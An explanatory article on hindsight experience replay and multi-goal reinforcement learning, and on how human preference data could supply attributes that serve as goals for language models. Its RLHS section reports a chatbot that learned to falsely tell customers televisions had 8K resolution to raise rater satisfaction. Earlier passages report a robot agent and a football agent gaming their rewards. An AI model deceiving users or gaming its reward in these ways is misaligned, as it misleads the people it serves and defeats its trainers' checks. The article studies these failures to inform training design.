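# Multi-goal reinforcement learning for training language models on several attributes at once

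## Background: goals, rewards and learning from failed attempts

Multi-goal reinforcement learning trains a single system to reach many different goals by including the current goal in its input. Most of the early work concerned simulated robots. An arm trained this way can push a box to any point on a table because it receives the target's coordinates along with the readings from its joints. The field's best-known technique, hindsight relabelling, allows the system to learn from failed attempts. When the arm leaves the box in the wrong place, the training algorithm replaces the original target with the box's final position, and the attempt counts as a success for that new target.

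Language models run into a similar problem. Someone may ask for an explanation that is correct, under a hundred words, polite and formatted as a numbered list. Each of these is an attribute, a property of a response that a person can ask for and judge. If training only rewards responses that have all four, a response with three gets the same reward as a response with none. If a model gets each attribute right half the time, independently of the others, one response in 16 has all four. With ten attributes, only one in 1,024 would have them all. Hindsight relabelling might let the model learn something from the other 1,023. Whether it can depends on details that are easier to see with a robot arm or a row of bits than with text.

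### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. It picks actions using a policy, which gives every possible action a probability in each state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes (runs from start to finish), it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because doing so brings more reward.

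Formally, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum of rewards,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Q-learning and policy-gradient methods are two common ways to find such a policy. Q-learning estimates a function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step from a state $s$ to a new state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q$. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates $Q$. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly,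 making all the actions in a run more probable if the run went well and less probable if it went badly. Training with human feedback mostly uses policy-gradient methods.

The two approaches differ in what data they can use, which matters a lot for relabelling. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines on-policy methods as those that need actions chosen by the agent's current policy, and off-policy methods as those that can learn from actions chosen by any policy, including human demonstrations. Q-learning is off-policy, while REINFORCE and PPO, two policy-gradient methods used on language models, are on-policy. An off-policy learner can therefore keep a replay buffer, a large store of past steps, and reuse old experience many times instead of discarding it after one update.

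All of this assumes that the agent receives some reward. In many problems, the reward is 0 for nearly every state and action, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches the goal by chance. This is called sparse reward. One remedy is to reward partial progress, known as reward shaping, but a badly chosen bonus changes what the agent learns. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for each contact with the ball and so learns to touch it repeatedly without trying to win.

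### How language models learn from feedback

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, and for several years the standard recipe for this has been reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert describes three steps. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers so that it follows instructions. They collect human judgements of which of two responses is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements as a score. Finally the language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely reused, these steps took roughly 10,000 examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the model close to where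 it started:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before this step, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Newer recipes add a stage in which the reward comes from checking an answer, for example to a maths problem, rather than from a reward model.

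This setup is simpler than the thermostat's in some ways. As Lambert points out, it usually treats the entire response as one action with one score at the end, and the response does not determine the next prompt. A single score is convenient, but a low one could mean that the response was wrong, rude or too long, so the training algorithm gets no information about what the response did achieve.

### Making the goal an input

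Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, observed that Q-learning could handle changing goals but did not use the structure of the problem, and proposed an algorithm that carried knowledge over from one goal to another. The algorithm beat Q-learning in a moderately large synthetic environment. Later work took the idea of all-goals updating from Kaelbling. *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that this is possible because Q-learning is off-policy, so a single step can update the agent's estimates for every goal, whichever one it was pursuing. For a long time this worked mainly in small problems, where a program could list every goal and keep a separate table for each. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies the next step as the Horde architecture of 2011, which kept one value function per goal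 and updated all of them from the same stream of experience.

Separate value functions for each goal cannot help with a goal that nobody has listed. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced them with a single function $V(s,g)$, which estimates how well an agent in state $s$ can expect to do at goal $g$. Nearby goals should have similar values, as nearby states do, so a neural network can estimate values for combinations of state and goal that it has not seen. In one test, the function was trained on correct values for goals in three rooms of a four-room maze. It could then guide an agent to goals in the fourth.

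That result was easier to achieve because the function described goals and states with the same features and had already been trained on states in the fourth room, so only the goals there were new. Schaul and colleagues also set aside what they called "the thorny issue of where goals come from", and mostly used states as goals. This causes no difficulty on a grid, but deciding where goals come from is a large part of the work for a language model.

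A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s,g)$, takes the goal as an input. Murphy distinguishes multi-goal learning, where the goal varies but the environment stays the same, from multi-task learning, where tasks can differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards.

The definitions that the rest of the field settled on come from Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, a paper from OpenAI. Each goal $g$ comes with a test $f_g(s)$, which equals 1 if state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. The agent receives $-1$ at every step where the test gives 0, and 0 once it gives 1. In addition there is a mapping $m(s)$, which takes any state and returns some goal that the state satisfies, so that

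$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

If a goal is a state to reach, the test is whether $s = g$, and the mapping returns the state itself. A goal can also specify only part of a state. If an agent moves in a plane and only has to reach a given horizontal position, the test compares $x$ with $g$, the mapping returns $x$, and the vertical position can be anything.

Relabelling needs both the mapping and the test. The mapping supplies the goal that replaces the original one after a failed attempt, and the test determines what reward each step should have earned under the new goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues remark that the mapping is not a very restrictive assumption and that one can usually supply it, as is the case for a box on a table.

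### Hindsight Experience Replay

The demonstration problem uses a row of $n$ bits. The state is the current row, and each action flips one bit. Every episode starts from a random row and has another random row as its target. The agent receives $-1$ at each step until all $n$ bits match the target, with no credit for a partial match.

With a few bits, random flipping occasionally hits the target. But the number of possible rows is $2^n$, which is 8,192 for 13 bits and more than a trillion for 40. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that beyond about 40 bits, a standard algorithm will never receive any reward other than $-1$, so it has nothing to learn from. Methods that push the agent to explore more do not help either, because the agent already visits many different rows and there are far too many to cover.

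In a small example with five bits, the agent starts at 00000 and the target is 10110. The agent flips the second bit, the fifth, the first, the first again and the fourth, ending at 01011. It never reaches the target, so it gets a reward of $-1$ on each of the five steps. If we replace the target with 01011, the same flips become a correct demonstration of how to reach it from 00000, with a reward of 0 on the last step.

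Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) builds this substitution into ordinary off-policy training:

1. The algorithm draws a goal $g$ and a starting state, and the agent acts towards $g$ with some randomness for exploration.
2. When the episode ends, the algorithm computes the reward of each step under $g$ and stores the step in the replay buffer with $g$ attached.
3. It picks one or more substitute goals. In the simplest version there is one, $m(s_T)$, the goal that the final state $s_T$ satisfies.
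4. For every substitute $g'$, it recomputes the reward of each step with the test $f_{g'}$ and stores a second copy of the step with $g'$ attached.
5. It draws random batches from the buffer, originals and copies together, and updates the network. Then it starts the next episode.

The fourth step is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to them. Flipping the second bit of 00000 gives 01000 whatever the agent's goal was. The recorded states and actions are therefore accurate under any goal, and only the goal and the rewards need changing. The agent chose those actions while pursuing a different goal, so they may differ from what its policy would choose under the new one, but an off-policy algorithm can still learn from them.

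HER also keeps the original episode in the buffer, still marked as a failure. The network learns from the copy how to reach 01011, but it doesn't learn directly how to reach 10110. It has to generalise to 10110 by seeing many pairs of rows and picking up the pattern (flip the bits that differ). Andrychowicz and colleagues note that an agent can learn this way to reach a goal it never reached in training. They also describe the method as an implicit curriculum, because the goals an untrained agent happens to achieve are easy ones, and harder ones enter the buffer as it improves.

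A deep Q-network without HER solved the task only up to $n = 13$. With HER it easily solved the task up to $n = 50$, where there are about 137 billion times as many possible rows. The task suits the method unusually well, though, because every bit works the same way and none interferes with another, so whatever the network learns about reached rows carries over to the rest. The paper also acknowledges that a reward for partial progress, based on the distance between the current row and the target, would solve this toy problem without relabelling. Rewarding partial progress is an obvious alternative to relabelling for language models too.

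### The robot-arm experiments

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch arm, a commercial robot with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm moved a box to a point on the table with its fingers locked. In sliding, it hit a puck so that the puck came to rest at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it lifted a box to a point in the air. The mapping $m$ returned the object's position. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted to avoid the hand-built rewards that robotics often needs, and they cite a brick-stacking system whose cost function had five complicated terms to balance. Their reward was 0 when the object was within a set distance of the target and $-1$ otherwise. An episode counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The learning algorithm was DDPG, an off-policy relative of Q-learning for continuous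 actions.

The paper gives its results as learning curves, averaged over five random seeds, with no table of success rates. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. DDPG with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states made some progress on sliding and none on the others. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly, though for sliding this depended on how the algorithm chose the substitute goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them:

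| Strategy | Substitute goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final | What the episode's last state achieved | Pushing and pick-and-place almost perfect; sliding weaker |
| Episode | What $k$ random states of the same episode achieved | Pushing and pick-and-place almost perfect; sliding weaker |
| Future | What $k$ random later states of the same episode achieved | All three almost perfect; best with $k$ = 4 or 8 |
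| Random | What $k$ random states from all of training achieved | The only strategy that fell short on pushing and pick-and-place |

The buffer holds $k$ relabelled copies of each original step, so at $k = 4$ four fifths of the data are relabelled. Performance fell when $k$ was above 8, because too small a share of the buffer still had the goals the agent had originally been given. Substitute goals seem most useful when the replayed actions led to them, and relabelled data seems to work as a supplement to ordinary data but not as a replacement.

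Some of the side experiments in "Hindsight Experience Replay" are just as relevant to language models. When every episode had the same target, DDPG with HER still did much better than DDPG alone, but it learned faster with varied targets, so the paper recommends training on many goals even if only one matters. With rewards based on distance to the target, neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task. The paper suggests this is because a distance reward measures something other than success and also penalizes clumsy movement, so that in some runs the arm learned to leave the box alone.

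The researchers also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with noise of about 1 cm in its position readings, it succeeded in five of five. Ten trials are too few to estimate the true success rate well, but they do show that the behaviour was not purely an artefact of the simulator. Some of the training had more help than the headline result suggests. Half of the training episodes for pick-and-place began with the box already in the gripper, though the group later found this unnecessary if some targets lay on the table. In the pushing task, the agent learned to meet the exact test of success in an unwanted way, by pressing the box into the table so that the simulated contact forces popped it out onto the target. The researchers added a penalty to stop this.

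### The 2018 request for research

A year later, much of the same group released its environments and a list of unsolved problems in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018). The environments are four tasks for the Fetch arm and a harder set for a simulated human-like hand, which had to turn a block, an egg or a pen to a given position. Every environment reports a `desired_goal` and an `achieved_goal` at each step, and programs can call its reward function to recompute the reward for any goal. This interface supplies the mapping and the test described earlier, which any environment must provide for HER to be used on it.

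In these benchmarks, DDPG with HER again did much better than DDPG alone, which often learned nothing on the hand tasks. The pen task was still only partly solved. Distance-based rewards had failed completely in 2017, but in 2018 DDPG with HER could learn from them, though less well than from the simple success-or-failure reward. DDPG without HER typically learned more easily from the distance-based rewards. Partial credit can therefore work, despite the 2017 result, and how well it works depends on the task, the form of the reward and the rest of the training setup. Plappert and colleagues plausibly explain the advantage of sparse rewards under HER by suggesting that it is easier for a network to separate success from failure than to predict a complicated distance.

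Several items on their list also apply to language models. The 2017 strategies for choosing substitute goals were rules of thumb, and the group asked whether an algorithm could learn which goals are most worth replaying. It warned that relabelling distorts the training data in ways that could, in theory, mislead the agent. It also asked how to combine HER with on-policy algorithms such as PPO. Ordinary replay data comes from a slightly older version of the policy, so it is close to what the current policy would do. Relabelled data is much further away because the algorithm has replaced the goal that the network receives. At the time, only preliminary results existed for policy-gradient methods, which later became standard for language models.

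### From robot states to text

The framework fits text fairly naturally. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and the text written so far.

| Element | Robot arm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal $g$ | Target position of the object | The prompt's requirements |
| State $s$ | Positions and speeds of arm and object | The text so far |
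| Action $a$ | A small movement of the gripper | The next token |
| Outcome | Where the object ends up | The finished response |
| Test $f_g(s)$ | Is the object close enough to the target? | Does the response meet the requirements? |
| Mapping $m(s)$ | Read off the object's position | Name requirements that the response does meet |

In some respects, HER suits text generation better than it suits the robot. HER joins the state and the goal end to end as input to its network, and a prompt that includes requirements has the same form. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the argument that the goal does not change the environment's response holds exactly. Murphy notes that HER works only if the reward depends on the current state and not on the path that led there. In text, the state contains the whole path, so length, format and tone are all properties of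 the final state. A text goal can also specify only part of the state, as "under a hundred words" leaves the subject open in the same way that a target for $x$ leaves $y$ open.

Earlier work has also expressed goals in words. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) treats natural-language instructions as an extension of goal-conditioned learning and uses a language model to write new instructions for an agent's past attempts.

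Relabelling will probably bring smaller gains for language models than it did in HER's most dramatic results, which came from agents that began at random and never succeeded without it. A language model can already write at this stage, and on many prompts it will meet every requirement some of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning can learn from those successes, which makes it a harder baseline to beat. Relabelling is most likely to beat it on prompts with many requirements, where full successes are still rare.

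Other parts carry over badly. First, text has no obvious mapping $m$. A box has one position, which a program can read, but a finished paragraph satisfies a practically endless number of descriptions. For example, it may have 83 words, contain four commas, mention Paris and sound slightly impatient. Most of these descriptions are things nobody would ask for, and nothing in the text indicates which one should become the new goal.

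Success in text is also often a matter of judgement. A program can count words exactly, but a person or another model has to decide whether a response is polite, or whether it answers an open question correctly, and either can be wrong. A wrong verdict can give an attempt a false label as well as a false reward. *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning* (2024) used a prompted language model to decide whether a state met a goal written in words, then trained small networks to imitate its verdicts with less computation. In BabyAI, a simple grid world with written instructions, those networks agreed with the environment's true rewards almost 100% of the time. This agreement could be measured because BabyAI provides true rewards, which don't exist for attributes such as politeness.

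Finally, the action space is enormous. The Fetch arm's action is four numbers, and the largest bit-flipping problem offered 50 choices per step. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 choices per step, which makes about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, compared with roughly $10^{15}$ rows of 50 bits. This count overstates the difficulty, because almost all of those responses are gibberish that a trained model would never write. The problem is more that the model concentrates on a tiny part of the space, and it can learn from relabelling only about attributes that appear in the responses it samples.

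## Choosing attributes from human feedback

Most true descriptions of a response are useless as goals because nobody would ask for them. To find the ones people would ask for, developers could start with the judgements they already collect to train reward models. These judgements are mostly comparisons, though, and turning a comparison into a goal takes a fair amount of work.

### What a comparison leaves out

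Suppose someone asks a model why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow. Response A gives overwatering as the most likely cause and suggests letting the soil dry out, in 30 words. Response B describes five possible causes and how to tell them apart, in 200 words. One rater picks A because she wants a quick answer. Another picks B because he thinks yellow leaves have too many possible causes to name just one.

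The dataset now contains both "A beats B" and "B beats A". A reward model trained on both will score the responses about equally, which matches neither rater's preference. Such conflicts are common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to illustrate tasks with no single correct preference. In its example, one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. The raters' reasons here are compatible, though. A 60-word answer with the two most common causes and a quick check for each might have pleased both, but nobody could tell that from the labels.

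Even if both raters had picked A, one might have liked its length and the other its tone. People usually guess such reasons from background knowledge. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume she chose it for its small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard reward model starts without that assumption and treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

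A comparison also has no pass mark. As *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, a reward model learns how to rank two options and not what makes a response good in an absolute sense. The usual model of comparisons, known as Bradley–Terry, makes this easy to see:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score of a response and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so the data cannot fix a score at which a response becomes good enough. If the plant actually has spider mites and neither response mentions them, the winner is still wrong.

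A response can also lose a comparison and still be acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 participants in Malaysia judge responses to 107 prompts on value-laden subjects. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The study therefore shows that losing responses can be acceptable, but it is weak evidence that people agree on particular answers.

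The most serious gap for relabelling is that the label doesn't record what the losing response achieved. A program can detect where a robot left a box, but when response B loses to response A, the developer knows only that one rater liked B less.

### Four ways to obtain attributes

The most direct approach is to write a list of attributes and have people rate every response on each one. This gives exactly the data that relabelling needs, but with ten attributes and three raters, a pair of responses takes 60 judgements, where a plain comparison takes three. A language model can do some of this work more cheaply. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), GPT-4o infers from existing comparisons which features probably led to each choice. It uses five dimensions (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness), each with five options.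 The options for style, for example, are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. The model has to pick one option per dimension, even if tone played no part in the rater's choice. A fixed list also misses any attribute that its writers did not think of, whether people or a model do the rating.

Another approach recovers the list from comparisons that already exist. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven widely used datasets. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one from the other to represent how the two responses in a pair differ. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that had to reconstruct each difference from about four features out of 32. A language model looked at pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description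 of it. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. Some of the results, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes between models) | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
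| PRISM (conversations about values) | Gives no personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment (also about values) | Emphasises concrete steps over mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, which is a lot for about four named differences per pair. Movva and colleagues also found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as an earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which prompts language models to turn comparisons into short written principles.

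This approach needs no new ratings, but it has limitations. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. So the method will probably miss correctness, the attribute people care about most. The features it finds also correlate with winning but don't necessarily cause it. And the method can find only attributes that differ within pairs. If both responses are always polite, the votes can't show whether raters value politeness. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instructions, but PRISM sampled responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values". PRISM's pairs differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differed mostly in content.

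A developer can also work from demonstrations, which are examples of good responses that aren't paired with worse ones. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), a simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses using eight features: helpfulness, harmlessness, length and the shares of several topics. The more a response resembles a demonstration, the higher its reward. The method uses separate classifiers for adult and child audiences, so the same feature can count differently for each.

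A small Qwen model trained first to imitate 4,000 demonstrations and then on this reward beat the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, according to a judge model. Imitation alone reached 79.0%. Imitation followed by training on the plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness reached only 73.8%, so learning the demonstrations' levels of these features worked better than pushing both as high as possible. Despite the paper's title, other language models wrote the demonstrations, so the method still needs to be tested on human writing. It also can't detect qualities that the demonstrations share with ordinary responses, or any quality outside the eight features.

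The remaining option is to ask people for their reasons, through written critiques or rubrics that list what a good answer needs. Each line of a rubric is already close to a goal, but someone who knows the subject has to write it, and writers tend to leave out what they take for granted. Critiques are harder to turn into goals. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one of the four features that Movva and colleagues had found active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random. Some of the mismatches are probably due to errors in the method, but explanations are also often brief, and people are not very good at describing why they chose something.

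A lighter version is to ask which features mattered alongside each comparison, as *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* does in a task about choosing mushrooms. A user who mentions colour and shape has also hinted that weight doesn't matter. In a similar study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, 899 people chose between moral options or between films. After each choice, some participants saw three guesses about their preferences and could keep or remove each one. This made predictions of their other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate for moral dilemmas. It made no detectable difference for films, but participants still preferred the resulting description of their tastes.

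### Attributes that rise and fall together

However a developer obtains the list, some of its attributes will overlap. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model propose preference dimensions in four domains, then scored each dimension's independence as the share of its variation that the others in its domain could not predict. The average scores were 0.90 for wines, 0.88 for moral dilemmas and 0.84 for films, but only 0.54 for responses from language models, where the dimensions included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. They calculated these scores from text embeddings, not human ratings, so the scores are only a rough guide to how much people's ratings would overlap.

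The features in *Dataset Featurization* (2025) have the same problem on a smaller scale. In its model of a Reddit dataset, "provides minimal detail and context" has a weight of −0.172 and "is longer and more detailed" has a weight of +0.170. Both seem to measure roughly the same attribute, so a developer who put both on the list would count it twice.

Correlated attributes cause more problems when each is a separate goal than when their scores are added into one reward. If clear responses are nearly always short, a reward for both will still favour responses that people like. But if an algorithm relabels those responses as successes at "be clear", the model may learn that "clear" means "short" and give two sentences to someone who asks for a clear explanation of a tax form. More data of the same kind won't help, because the model needs examples that are long and clear, or short and confusing.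 Developers can ask the model for such examples when they sample responses.

### Thresholds and context

A goal needs a test that a response either passes or fails. For the robot arm, the researchers chose a distance from the target. Length is just as easy to test if the goal includes a number, such as "under 80 words", because nobody has to agree on what "short" means. Politeness and clarity are harder to test because they have no unit of measurement.

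Preference data is little help in setting a cut-off. The 19-point advantage for formatting on LMArena is an average effect, so it doesn't show how many headings are too many. Wiliński and colleagues partly address this by including the square of each feature, which allows the reward to peak at a moderate length instead of always favouring shorter or longer answers. However, the peak doesn't show how far from it an answer can be before it becomes unacceptable.

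Direct pass-or-fail ratings provide a threshold for each attribute, but they are somewhat less consistent than comparisons. When Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model score options on each dimension, they consistently got better scores by asking it to compare two options than by asking for a value for each. A developer could combine the two methods, using comparisons to rank responses from least to most polite and then asking people where in the ranking responses start to count as polite.

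The raters will not all choose the same cutoff for a short answer. If 95% of them call a 40-word answer short, 50% call a 110-word answer short, and 5% call a 250-word answer short, it would be safest to give length labels only to answers that nearly all raters agree on. The other answers can still be used for relabelling, because they will usually have some other attribute that can serve as their goal.

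Preferences that depend on context are harder to handle. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that Community Alignment shows a 34-point penalty for sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. Hostility to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still apply the penalty to questions where sustainability matters. Similarly, the penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF might teach a model to sound confident when it should not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that people may want a cautious answer in a safety-critical setting but dislike one in casual conversation.

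Goals avoid much of this problem because the user supplies the context. If the model is brief only when someone asks, nobody has to decide whether brevity is good in general. Context becomes a problem again when an algorithm has to pick a new goal for an old response. If a model answers a request for a wedding speech in 12 words, the response meets the goal "write a wedding speech in under 15 words", but hardly anyone would ask for that.

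### Disagreement between raters, and who writes the list

Two raters can disagree about whether a response has an attribute or about whether that attribute is good, and goals only help with the second kind of disagreement. In the houseplant example, both raters could see that A was short, but they disagreed about whether short was better. A goal-conditioned model could satisfy both by giving each the kind of answer they asked for.

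Many real disagreements seem to be of this sort. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48%, which would lead a developer to train the model to avoid paragraphs. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, and raters differed more on this than on any other feature. Datasets also conflict, with jokes raising the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowering it on HH-RLHF. Mixing such data can teach a reward model spurious cues, which is worse than the preferences cancelling out. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn cues such as text format.

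Adding politeness to the training goal doesn't help if raters cannot agree on whether a response is polite, because some of the labels will be wrong. Disagreement doesn't always reflect stable differences between people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same rater may judge differently under different working conditions, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some of the answers raters give reflect no underlying preference at all. Using a model to rate responses doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), scores from reward models and judge models matched human ratings much less closely on examples where annotators disagreed.

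Someone also has to decide which attributes to include, and raters' choices are a poor substitute for that decision. The largest effect on LMArena was a preference against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where this preference was strongest, a reward model trained on the data improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing scores 25%, with no loss elsewhere. They also suggest tailoring formatting, but not politics, to individual users, to avoid echo chambers. Both choices seem sensible, but the researchers made them using their own judgement rather than deriving them from the votes. Wiliński and colleagues likewise leave the choice of features to the developer, and Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that a list written by a language model may inherit that model's biases.

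### What comparisons can reveal in theory

Movva and colleagues found their features in the text before looking at the votes. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) show that the simpler approach of having an algorithm discover the separate objectives from the votes alone mostly fails, even when raters can give richer answers.

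In their setting, a rater can prefer A, prefer B, call the two equivalent, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. They assume that the rater privately scores each option on $d$ objectives. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between A's scores and B's. Each answer then gets a strength:

$$h_{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{B} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{std}(\delta) + \beta.$$

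The stronger an answer, the more likely the rater is to give it. If A is better by 3 on both of two objectives, the sum is large and the rater will probably prefer A. If A is better by 3 on one and worse by 3 on the other, the sum is zero but the standard deviation ($\mathrm{std}$) is large, so the rater will probably call the pair incomparable.

The rater's answers depend only on the sum and the spread, so sets of objectives that agree on both produce the same data. With two objectives, the algorithm can still recover them, although it can't tell which is which and learns the strength of the conflict between them only up to a scale factor. With three or more, infinitely many sets fit the data equally well. For example, the differences $(2, -1, -1)$ and $(0, \sqrt{3}, -\sqrt{3})$ both sum to zero and have the same spread. In the first, A is much better on one objective and slightly worse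 on the other two, while in the second, A is equal on one, better on another and worse on the third. A rotation turns one into the other, and applying it to every pair's differences leaves all the predicted answers unchanged.

If the true objectives are correctness, brevity and politeness, the algorithm might return three blends of them. The blends would still add up to the right total, and Drago and colleagues prove that a policy trained on that total loses nothing. But nobody could write an individual blend, such as 60% correctness and 40% politeness, as a goal.

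The model is also hard to fit. With more than one objective, no model that meets Drago and colleagues' basic requirements has a convex loss (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms), so training can settle on a solution that is not the best. The resulting error can include a part that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more data. These results assume that the number of objectives is known, and the authors illustrate them only in a small grid world. The identification result is also specific to their model, although they conjecture that any method using only these four answers will have a similar limit. At least for now, attribute names need to come from somewhere other than the votes.

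### Judging before or after the consequences

Some attributes are not visible in a response. Whether shopping advice was helpful depends on what the customer bought and whether it worked. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared feedback given right after a conversation with feedback given after seeing its consequences.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated customer who was choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customer could not. The customer then bought one or nothing. True utility was −1 for a product that lacked what the customer needed, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater, and provided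 11,000 comparisons for each task.

When the rater judged right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. For instance, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the rater first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that no option had 8K. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is imperfect, because the chatbot's claims cannot influence the simulated outcome the way they influence a customer's expectations. They also report gains in both utility and satisfaction in an online study with people.

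RLHS is easy to confuse with Hindsight Experience Replay because of its name, but it doesn't replace any goals. Hindsight here means that the rater judges the response against the original goal with better information. Bad advice still counts as bad, and usually gets a lower rating than before.

RLHS is still relevant to choosing goals. If a rater calls the false 8K claim "helpful" and an algorithm relabels the response as a success at helpfulness, the model learns to make false claims whenever someone asks for help. An attribute that depends on a response's consequences is a risky goal unless whoever judges it can see those consequences.

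### Deciding whether an attribute can be a goal

A developer with a list of candidate attributes can put each one through three checks.

1. *State it.* Write the attribute as an instruction that a user might plausibly give, with its threshold. "Under 80 words" and "no technical terms without a definition" both work. "Good style" needs to become something more specific first.
2. *Have two people judge it separately.* Give both the same 100 or so responses and have them mark each as a pass or a fail. Raw agreement can mislead. If each person passes 90 of the 100, they will agree on about 82 by chance, so agreement on 90 is worth much less than it seems. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the result is low, the two should compare the responses they disagreed on, rewrite the definition and try again on new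 ones.
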